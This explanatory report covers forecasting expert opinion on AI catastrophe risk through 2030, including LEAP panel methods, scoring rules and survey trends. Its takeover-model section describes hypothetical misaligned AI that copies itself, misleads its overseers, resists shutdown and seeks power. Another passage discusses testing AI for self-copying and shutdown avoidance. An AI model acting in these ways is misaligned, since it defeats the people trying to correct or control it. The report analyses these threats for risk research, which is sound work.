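# Forecasting how expert understanding of AI risk will change by 2030

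## What is being forecast

Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could cause a disaster large enough to threaten civilisation, and those who accept the possibility disagree about how it would happen. They are mostly concerned with advanced AI, meaning systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work. Expert opinion has changed in recent years and will probably change again as developers release more capable systems, testers learn what those systems do, and governments respond or fail to respond. Forecasting this change means assigning probabilities to what informed people will believe, by 2030 and beyond, about how large the danger is and where it comes from.

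The methods come from forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known, and from surveys of the same specialists repeated each year. The subject has practical importance because governments that fund safety research or draft rules for AI plan several years ahead, and their advisers in 2030 may hold different views from their advisers today.

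### Two separate questions

Predicting what experts will believe about the risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 is different from estimating the risk itself, and a forecaster can get one right and the other wrong. Suppose that AI will never cause a catastrophe, but that in 2029 an AI system with badly set permissions shuts down a regional power grid and several hundred people die. The median researcher's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century then rises from 5% to 15%. A forecaster who predicted that experts would become more worried would be right about the experts, even though the risk of catastrophe was zero the whole time.

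A forecast of what experts will believe is easily mistaken for a forecast of what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, has a standing panel called LEAP (the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel). One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A reader objected that a forecast of vote share is not a probability of winning, since someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might put the chance of victory at 70% or at 90%. The institute then corrected the wording.

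The two questions are still connected, because experts respond to evidence and other people treat their responses as evidence. In a 2023 adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why, one of the most informative questions for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that a change of mind among people you trust suggests surprising new information.

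### The takeover model

A risk model is an account of the steps by which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, with or without a probability. The standard one ends with AI systems taking control from people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke it into six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it, with 2070 as the deadline:

1. Developers become able, at a bearable cost, to build systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as research, strategy and persuasion, that make plans in pursuit of objectives, and that model accurately what power over people would make possible.
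2. Developers have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways turn out much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

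The third premise is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers train a modern system by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing out its aims line by line, and more than one set of aims can produce the same good scores. A misaligned system can be competent at pursuing the wrong aims, more like an employee who skilfully steals from the company than a trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price. The trading system had the right objective but pursued it badly.

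Many kinds of misaligned behaviour would not threaten humanity's future. Carlsmith's example is a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, cuts off one of two towns in certain storms. The argument that misalignment could lead to a takeover also relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that the same intermediate goals are useful for very different final aims. Whatever a system's aims, it will usually achieve more of them if it keeps running, keeps its present objectives, becomes more capable, and acquires better technology and more resources. It could pursue these intermediate goals without malice or a wish to survive for its own sake. The claim applies only to systems that plan strategically in pursuit of a flawed objective, and Carlsmith would find it substantially reassuring if the work people want from AI turned out not to require such planning.

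In a small demonstration, OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet the players learned strategies that depended on controlling the blocks and ramps. The game is very simple, and it is unclear how much the players planned, so the result illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how often it would operate in the real world.

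Loss of control separates this model from ordinary industrial disasters. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable AI system with a flawed objective might also work against the people trying to fix the problem. It might copy itself, mislead its overseers or resist a shutdown, because each of these would help it reach its objective.

Carlsmith also assigned a probability to each premise in the chain. His original figures for the first four were 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, which multiply to about 13.5%, and the last two brought the total down to roughly 5%. This matters for forecasting expert opinion because a single finding about one premise can change the final estimate substantially. If an expert raises the third premise, that alignment is hard, from 40% to 80% and leaves the rest alone, the final estimate doubles.

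McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*. Takeover by AI was the most common story among them, although two rejected it outright. Harm could also come from misuse or accidents. In misuse, people direct an AI system to do harm, as a hostile state might. In an accident, a system with no harmful aim fails at something many lives depend on. Richard Ngo, one of the interviewees, expected the line between misalignment and misuse to blur.

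### Three kinds of change

Expert understanding of AI risk can change in the probability experts assign to it, the mechanism they think most important, and how much they agree with one another. A forecaster needs to specify which of these they are predicting, because each can change without the others.

Carlsmith's own estimate is a clear example of a change in probability. It rose from about 5% in April 2021 to above 10% by May 2022, while the six premises stayed the same.

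Changes in how experts think a catastrophe would happen are easier to miss. In both 2026 and 2030, a researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. In 2026 she might think most of that risk comes from AI takeover, and by 2030 that most of it comes from terrorists using AI to design a pathogen. A survey of only the total probability would record no change, though she would now want different laws and research.

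The level of agreement among experts can also change without moving the average. Suppose five experts put the risk at 1% and five put it at 19%, so that the mean and median are both 10%. If all ten put it at 10% four years later, the mean and median are the same, but the experts have gone from evenly divided to unanimous. The reverse can happen too, and a policymaker who sees only the median would miss either change.

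### Whose opinion counts

Three groups usually count as experts here, and each knows a different part of the takeover model. Machine-learning researchers, who build and study AI systems, have the most to contribute on what developers can build. AI safety researchers, who study how those systems could go wrong and how to prevent it, have the most to contribute on whether training produces the intended aims. Policy experts, who study what governments and companies are likely to do, have the most to contribute on incentives and society's response. LEAP uses a broader group that includes economists.

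Occupation may matter less than one would expect. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on questions about AI progress, 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not far above the 5% expected by chance. Selection by prior belief is probably a larger problem when the subject is risk. Everyone McLean approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and he could not get an interview with anyone from MIRI, an older safety organisation that several of his respondents criticised. A panel's median can therefore change between surveys because its membership changed, even if no one revised an opinion.

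Many of these studies include superforecasters as well as experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which introduced the results of a 2022 tournament, described the two groups as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". Experts know the technology, but they may have entered the field because they were already worried about it, or their careers may depend on it. Superforecasters know less about AI, but they have shown that they can weigh unfamiliar evidence and estimate probabilities sensibly.

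The evidence so far doesn't clearly favor either claim. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had come due by mid-2025, found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both beat educated members of the public, and both underestimated AI progress. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in one large comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days, which is a weak basis for trusting anyone's forecasts about 2100. Predicting what a panel will say in 2030 is much closer to the kind of forecasting that earned superforecasters their reputation.

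People who understand AI risk may still be poor at predicting opinion about it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that participants strongly concerned about AI risk overestimated the long-range forecasts that other participants would give.

### Cruxes and conditional forecasts

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's estimate of the risk. One crux from the 2023 collaboration was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would raise the estimates of sceptics, who put little trust in theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. If there were no such finding, the people who were worried would be reassured, since years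 of progress would have passed without those abilities appearing.

A good crux needs a real chance of going either way. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development. If it happens, her estimate drops to 6.2%; if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The two outcomes, weighted by their chances, average out at the 25% she started with:

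0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

The answer will change her estimate by about 7.5 percentage points on average. An event that would raise her estimate from 25% to 75%, but that she thinks has a 1% chance of happening, would change it by only about one point on average, even though it sounds far more important. The event will almost certainly not occur, and she will learn almost nothing if it doesn't.

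The figures of 6.2% and 29.7% are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities assuming that some other event does or doesn't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a real example from a LEAP survey in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

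Answers like these help predict future opinion. An expert who gave those two figures has an overall estimate today that lies between them, depending on how likely she thinks each kind of progress is. If rapid progress becomes undeniable by 2030, she should report 10%. Her estimate will have risen even though her theory of how AI could go wrong is the same. Only later surveys can show whether people follow their own conditional forecasts.

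### What counts as a catastrophe

The word "catastrophe" covers very different events in different studies.

| Source | What counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP survey | Over 10% of the world's population dies within five years | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
| 2022 tournament, "extinction" question | The human population falls below 5,000 | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Extinction, or unrecoverable collapse: for at least a million years, world output stays under $1 trillion a year or the population stays under one million | Beginning before 2100 |
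| Carlsmith | Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to AI systems, destroying its long-term potential | By 2070 |

According to *The Extinction Tournament*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would meet even the mildest of these thresholds, which requires the deaths to occur within five years. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades.

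The definitions also don't form a simple scale from bad to worse, because two definitions can each cover outcomes that the other excludes. Daniel Filan, another of McLean's interviewees, imagined AI systems that run the world's economy and leave humans something like a wildlife reserve the size of Australia. That could count as an existential catastrophe under the definition most of the interviewees used, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but a survey that counts deaths might not include it. A pandemic that killed 15% of humanity in two years, followed by a full recovery, would count in such a survey but not under the interviewees' definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects equating existential catastrophe with human extinction, partly because extinction is inevitable sooner or later.

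The choice of definition can outweigh real differences of opinion. In the 2022 tournament, the same AI experts, in the same months, gave a median probability of 12% for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, on the 10%-of-deaths definition, and 3% for extinction. Comparing the first figure from one year with the second from another would wrongly suggest a sharp fall in concern. A comparison over time therefore needs the same event, deadline and conditions.

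### Three views of where opinion is heading

Some forecasters expect experts to become more worried about AI, because each year will bring more direct evidence of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. Others expect fear of an AI takeover to fade as systems become more capable and still do roughly what people ask. Others expect experts to stay worried, but about something else, such as people using AI to seize power or a slow loss of human influence over institutions.

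## How questions about future expert opinion are asked, settled and scored

Predictions about expert opinion on AI risk are harder to check than predictions about the weather, because no instrument measures what researchers as a whole believe. If someone predicts that by 2030 "the field will have realised that takeover was the wrong worry", two careful people could read the same papers in 2031 and disagree about whether the prediction came true.

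When no direct observation can settle a question, the usual solution is to resolve it by asking a named panel, a method called intersubjective resolution. The hard part is then choosing the panel and wording the question.

### Four ways to ask

The simplest kind of question asks whether a named group's later estimate will cross a set threshold. One example is whether the median expert in LEAP's last survey of 2030 will put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 above 10%. The answer is easy to check, but it depends on who is still on the panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14% of the people invited and 28% of those who answered had ties to effective altruism, a movement about doing the most good with limited resources. The paper counts anyone who works on AI safety as having such ties. If these people put the risk at 20%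 on average and everyone else put it at 4%, reducing their share of the panel from 28% to 14% would lower the panel's average from 8.5% to 6.2% without anyone changing their mind.

Murphy and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to groups that answered more often. The correction made no meaningful difference to their early results, but those concerned AI progress and adoption, where views about catastrophe matter less. A safer method is to compare only the people who answered both times, as LEAP did in 2026 with 264 experts and superforecasters. The answer format also has to stay the same. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the survey asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds of "1 in X" and listed some familiar rare events for comparison.

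A question can instead ask what share of a panel will agree with a statement. LEAP's second survey asked what percentage of its experts would say, at the end of 2030, that AI systems still had various "serious" cognitive limitations, such as making up plausible but false information. This form shows disagreement that a median hides, but it relies on everyone reading the statement the same way. Two experts can agree on how often a system invents facts but disagree on whether that is serious. Concrete questions can also be ambiguous. Murphy and colleagues threw out the answers to one about AI tutoring in American schools because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

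Another option is to let a judge decide what the consensus is. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have taken up questions this broad, including whether AI risk is being misunderstood. The judge needs a lot of discretion to decide which researchers count and whether silence means agreement, so forecasters end up predicting the judge's decision. LEAP keeps human judgement as a fallback. If the normal source for a mathematics test score disappears, the institute decides with advice from at least three outside experts, but a test score requires much less interpretation than the word "consensus".

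The last form asks experts how much their own uncertainty will shrink. LEAP already collects low, middle and high estimates from each person on many questions. The median expert gave a low estimate of 9% and a high estimate of 28% for the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. If the same experts answer again in 2029, the gap will probably be smaller, partly because less can happen in one year than in five. In the 2025 survey, the standard deviation of the experts' combined forecasts on this question was 5.7 percentage points for 2025, 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030. A fairer test would compare five-year forecasts made in 2025 with five-year forecasts made in 2030.

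Deference to peers can distort a panel's answers to any question. LEAP shows its members how their forecasts compare with everyone else's. An expert who then moves towards the median may have learned something from her colleagues, or she may dislike disagreeing with them. Either way, the panel looks more certain and more united, even if nobody has learned anything new about AI. LEAP also collects written explanations with each forecast, and readers can use these as a partial check by seeing whether people who moved mention new evidence.

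### The panel

LEAP began in June 2025, and 339 experts completed at least one of its first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The organisers wanted people a government would be most likely to consult, so they invited highly cited researchers, technical staff at AI companies and researchers at think tanks. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also take part.

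A new survey with five or six questions goes out roughly every month. An expert who completes a full year earns $2,000 and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The institute plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat some questions annually, so it can follow changes in the opinions of individuals as well as groups.

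Most people invited to join the panel don't. The organisers listed about 4,000 candidates in the four fields, and 280 of them (7%) completed a survey. The rest of the 339 participants came from other sources, such as recommendations. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of the people invited and 8% of those who answered. Weighting raises their share to 16% by counting the few who replied more heavily, but they may not think like the colleagues who declined. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second surveys, then by only 4% before the third.

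Answers to LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) need careful reading. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panellists will agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for this question as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

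The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. An expert who gave exactly these answers would put the overall chance of a majority by 2050 at 40% (80% of 50%) and by 2065 at 60%, so it would be misleading to report 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not.

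The definition isn't stable either. A footnote to the same announcement describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the *best* humans at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system might beat nine out of ten professionals in every occupation and still lose to the best, so panellists who agree completely about what it can do could still vote differently. The question also depends on a panel lasting for decades, and most of the people who would vote on AGI in 2080 are not members today.

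### The 23% dispute

LEAP's first survey included the vote-share question whose result the institute misreported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, an effective collaborator in the moderate one, and as good as or better than the best people in most domains in the rapid one. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

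In the 10 November 2025 version of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance of the world most closely mirroring" the rapid scenario. The public announcement dropped the words "most closely". A reader objected because the question had only asked which of three descriptions would fit reality best, and even the best might not fit well. One of the report's authors agreed to fix the announcement.

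The reader then raised the larger objection that a vote share isn't a probability. The author at first defended the presentation, arguing that a well-chosen crowd's judgement can substitute for the truth. A second critic found that a footnote in the report described yet another question, about the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. By 2 December the institute had corrected the report and the announcement.

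The distinction matters because the same predicted share can go with very different probabilities. Here are three imaginary forecasters who all answer 23%:

| Forecaster | What she expects in December 2030 | Chance that "rapid" gets the most votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" whatever happens, because people read the descriptions differently | About 0% |
| Beth | A 23% chance that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does | 23% |
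| Cara | A 40% chance that half the panel chooses "rapid", and a 60% chance that only 5% do | 40% |

Cara's answer comes from weighting her two possibilities:

0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 5% = 23%

The institute's original wording would be correct only if every expert thought like Beth. As Barnfield and co-authors explain in a 2025 article on election forecasts, you can't turn a vote share into a chance of winning without knowing how uncertain the forecaster is about the share. LEAP didn't ask about that uncertainty. Voters also commonly confuse vote share with the chance of winning. In a Pew Research Center experiment, people saw a candidate's projected vote share, probability of winning, or both, and every group misjudged how likely the candidate was to win.

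Cara's best answer depends on how the institute scores her. LEAP uses squared error for questions like this, so an answer ten points off is penalised four times as much as one five points off. Her best answer is then her average, 23%, which has an expected penalty of 486, compared with 810 for an answer of 5%. If LEAP used the plain distance between the forecast and the result, she would do better with 5%, because she thinks that is the most likely result. Few people would work this out in the middle of a survey. One panellist, a superforecaster, later said that he had misread the question.

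The institute asked panellists to predict a vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so nobody could score a panellist's own opinion, whereas votes are easy to count. It also wanted useful answers from stubborn panellists, since someone who will call progress rapid no matter what happens can still predict well what everyone else will say. The second critic suggested keeping the vote but also asking each panellist for her own probability of rapid progress, her probability that each scenario will get the most votes, and the share she expects to agree with her if she turns out to be right.

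People also disagreed about the scenario descriptions. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and some household robots can load a dishwasher. The first reader gave such capabilities less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving by the end of 2030. The author replied that other people thought they had already arrived. People who disagree this much about present capabilities will also disagree when they vote in 2030, and a forecaster has to allow for that. The 23% is still a usable prediction of the vote, and the institute can check it in December 2030.

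### Scoring a probability

A proper scoring rule is a formula that compares a probability forecast with what happened, and under which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The two most common are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower Brier score is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

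Take the earlier question of whether the median expert's estimate will be above 10% in 2030. A forecaster who says 80% would get these scores, shown beside those for a more cautious and a more confident forecast:

| Forecast | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Logarithmic, if yes | Logarithmic, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

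Suppose she believes the chance is 70%. If she says 70%, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, it worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Saying 50% also gives 0.25. Her expected logarithmic score is also best when she is honest, at −0.61 for saying 70%, compared with −0.69 for 50% and −0.76 for 90%. A rule that measured just the distance between forecast and outcome would encourage her to exaggerate, because her expected penalty would be 0.42 if she said 70% but 0.30 if she said 100%.

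The two rules differ most when a confident forecaster is wrong. The Brier score can't get worse than 1, but the logarithmic score has no such limit, and someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a score of minus infinity.

*Kairosis* (2024), a paper on combining forecasts, reports scores for 650 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus. The average forecast had a Brier score of 0.179 and a logarithmic score of −0.560. The median forecast on each question did better, with averages of 0.138 and −0.438. A person who answered 50% every time would get 0.25 and −0.69.

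Neither scoring rule helps much with rare events. Rose Hadshar reports, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, that the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, 35 times the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.01%. If no catastrophe happens, their Brier scores will differ by about 0.00001, which is far too little to show who had the better judgement.

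LEAP uses the Brier score for probabilities. For low, middle and high estimates of a quantity, it uses a rule with lopsided penalties. The low estimate should have only a 25% chance of being too high, so the penalty for guessing too high is three times the penalty for guessing too low by the same amount. However, the way an organiser turns scores into money can undo a proper scoring rule's incentive to report honestly. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can encourage people to report more extreme forecasts than they believe, since a cautious forecaster rarely finishes first.

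### Paying people to predict each other

These rules need an outcome, and some questions won't have one for decades. For such cases Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed rewarding forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. In their recommended version it works as follows:

1. An organiser recruits forecasters with good track records and divides them into two teams that work independently.
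2. Both teams research the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Members share what they find within their own team.
3. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
4. The organiser calculates both medians and pays each forecaster according to how close she came. The penalty grows with the square of the distance.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce honest answers. If two people have to meet in a city and can't communicate, each will go to the place the other is most likely to choose. Similarly, forecasters who all expect the others to try to be accurate should give the most accurate answer they can find.

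Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can settle on more than one answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths. They can say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after building a serious model. If all three choose the same one of these numbers, they all win, and none of them gains by changing. But suppose Anna always builds the serious model, and the others know that at least one person in the group will. Bob and Charlie can then win only by building it too.

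This solution assumes that people who do the work expect others who do it to reach the same answer. That is reasonable for many questions, but less so for AI risk. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters had from June to October to research the questions and argue with one another. At the end, the AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was still 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

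The main evidence for the method is an experiment in the same paper, which had not been peer reviewed. The researchers recruited 1,284 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for studies, and gave them ten forecasting tasks whose answers would later be known. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first had no incentive to be accurate. The second earned more for being close to the real outcome, under a proper scoring rule. The third earned more for being close to the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. People who predicted the superforecasters' forecasts were about as accurate as those who predicted the outcome. Any difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and both groups did better than the one with no incentive.

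Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can check. He adds that people in the reciprocal group spent as much time and consulted as many sources as people who expected a comparison with reality. He also cautions that the experiment had ordinary participants predict superforecasters, whose own scores depended on the real outcomes, rather than having two equal groups predict each other. The participants may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth. Two teams of experts who distrust each other might behave differently.

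A second study did use two teams of superforecasters, who predicted each other's estimates of how 13 American government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' medians were fairly similar, and Karger and colleagues argue that the resulting ranking of policies holds up in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government didn't adopt, so the teams' agreement doesn't show that they were right.

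### Does it reward guessing the consensus?

Rewarding forecasters for matching another team's answers does, to some extent, encourage them to ignore what only they know. Lehmann illustrates the problem with a game in which two players label the same picture and win if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. Similarly, an AI researcher who has seen an alarming result inside her company will earn more by ignoring it if she thinks the other team won't know about it.

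Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But this result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If each person has a 1% chance, which seems more realistic for an unpublished result at an AI company, the other team will miss it about 60% of the time. A person who does find it also has to convince her teammates before it affects their median.

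Other experiments show that rewarding agreement can make people less honest. Lehmann describes one in which participants played a simple game many times and earned money when their reports matched. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, while people on a flat fee were more honest. That game was unusually easy to exploit, and telling the truth took no effort, whereas a forecast about AI takes hours of work that a flat fee doesn't reward. In a more encouraging 2025 study, also in his review, people whose pay depended on combined forecasts judged unlikely events about as accurately as people scored with the Brier score.

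The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030, and the people who scored well were less worried about AI. Among the superforecasters in the top fifth, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the AI experts in the top fifth, who numbered only five, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. This is uncertain evidence that better forecasters see less danger, because the superforecasters may simply have known what their friends thought. Hadshar found that they scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups did about equally well at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts together.

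Economists have designed more complicated schemes to protect unusual opinions. In the best known, the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than predicted score higher, so a minority view can still score well. Lehmann found little evidence that the formula itself works. Most studies told participants that honesty would earn them the most money, without explaining why. That message made people more truthful, but it would probably have done so whatever the formula.

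Most of this matters less when the forecast is about expert opinion itself. A forecaster predicting LEAP's 2030 results is supposed to guess the consensus, and the 2030 survey will show whether she was right, so an ordinary proper scoring rule is enough. The objection applies fully only when someone treats the consensus as a measure of how dangerous AI is.

When a question can't be settled any other way, LEAP's organisers expect to ask panellists for their best estimates, and they will probably reward those estimates by comparing them with other panellists' answers. If they do the same for questions about risk in the 2030 survey, an expert who thinks the danger is 30% might report 5% because she expects her colleagues to say that. The survey would then understate both her concern and the level of disagreement. To measure opinion, it would be better to pay respondents a flat fee for saying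 what they think and to keep the accuracy prizes for the people who forecast the survey's results.

### What can be scored before 2030

Repeated surveys give the fastest feedback. A forecaster can predict today how LEAP's median expert will answer a question when it is repeated in 2027, 2028 and 2029. But three or four such forecasts are a small sample. When an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time, a forecaster who said 70% gets a worse Brier score than one who said 50%. It takes dozens of questions to separate skill from luck, so it helps to ask about several panels and several risks.

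Many technical questions that might change experts' minds are also answered early. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of the longest software task AI systems would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3.1 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

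Conditional forecasts can only be partly scored. Suppose a forecaster says that the median estimate of catastrophe will be 10% in 2030 if most panellists think progress has been rapid, and 3% if they don't. Only one of these forecasts can be scored, because only one of the conditions will be met. A conditional forecast also doesn't show whether the condition causes the outcome. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates. A forecaster might expect more deaths in places with a mandate, even if she thinks masks save lives, because governments impose mandates when an outbreak is bad. Similarly, experts might be more worried if governments have passed strict AI laws, because the worry led to the laws.

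Forecasts of the risk itself can't be scored by 2030. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose using predictions of other forecasters' judgements to assess long-range scenarios, the quality of explanations and the likely effect of safety measures, none of which has an outcome that can be checked soon. They argue that this would be worthwhile even if the benefits reached only one to five years into the future. Prizes for accuracy don't solve the problem because, as Lehmann notes, a forecaster can't expect to collect one after a global catastrophe. If her reward depends only on the outcome, she does best to say that the catastrophe won't happen, whatever she believes.

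## How far expert opinion has moved so far

A forecast of what experts will believe in 2030 should start from how much their beliefs have changed in the past. The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. A 2022 forecasting tournament and the LEAP panel add more detailed measurements. The three sources differ on how much opinion has moved, and even on the direction, and much of the difference comes from who answered.

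### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has emailed four surveys to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, asking what they expect from AI. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, also reports the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

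| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of the worst outcomes | Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% ("extremely bad") | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% ("extremely bad") | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% (extinction or disempowerment) | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% (extinction or disempowerment) | 2042 |

Human-level AI here means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents give their dates assuming that no major disruption holds back scientific work.

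The probabilities column combines answers to two different questions, so only its last two rows are directly comparable. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the median probabilities that researchers in the 2016 round gave to five possible long-run effects of human-level AI: 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad, such as human extinction. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) found the same 5% for extremely bad effects six years later. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A future in which people live comfortably but no longer control anything could count under this question but not as "extremely bad" under the first.

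The median doubled between those two rows, but the mean hardly moved. It was 16.2% in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and 18.3% in 2024. People tend to answer this kind of question in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few more respondents choose the higher number. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the 2024 question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave a probability of at least 10%. If about two dozen of them had said 5% instead, the combined median would have been below 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, depending on the version of the question. Concern probably rose, but by less than the doubled median suggests.

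The expected date of human-level AI has moved much further. It was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year difference are elapsed time, and the other 19 are a change in the forecast. Twelve of the 19 came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT.

The dates in this trend depend on how AI Impacts words the question. Respondents give dates decades later when asked when every occupation will be fully automatable than when asked when machines will be better at every task. The year with a 50% chance of full automation was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The 2024 date was 56 years later than the date for machines being better at every task, and that gap is about three times as large as the second date's shift over eight years. Portfolio says the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large.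 Both dates have moved earlier, so the direction is better established than any particular year.

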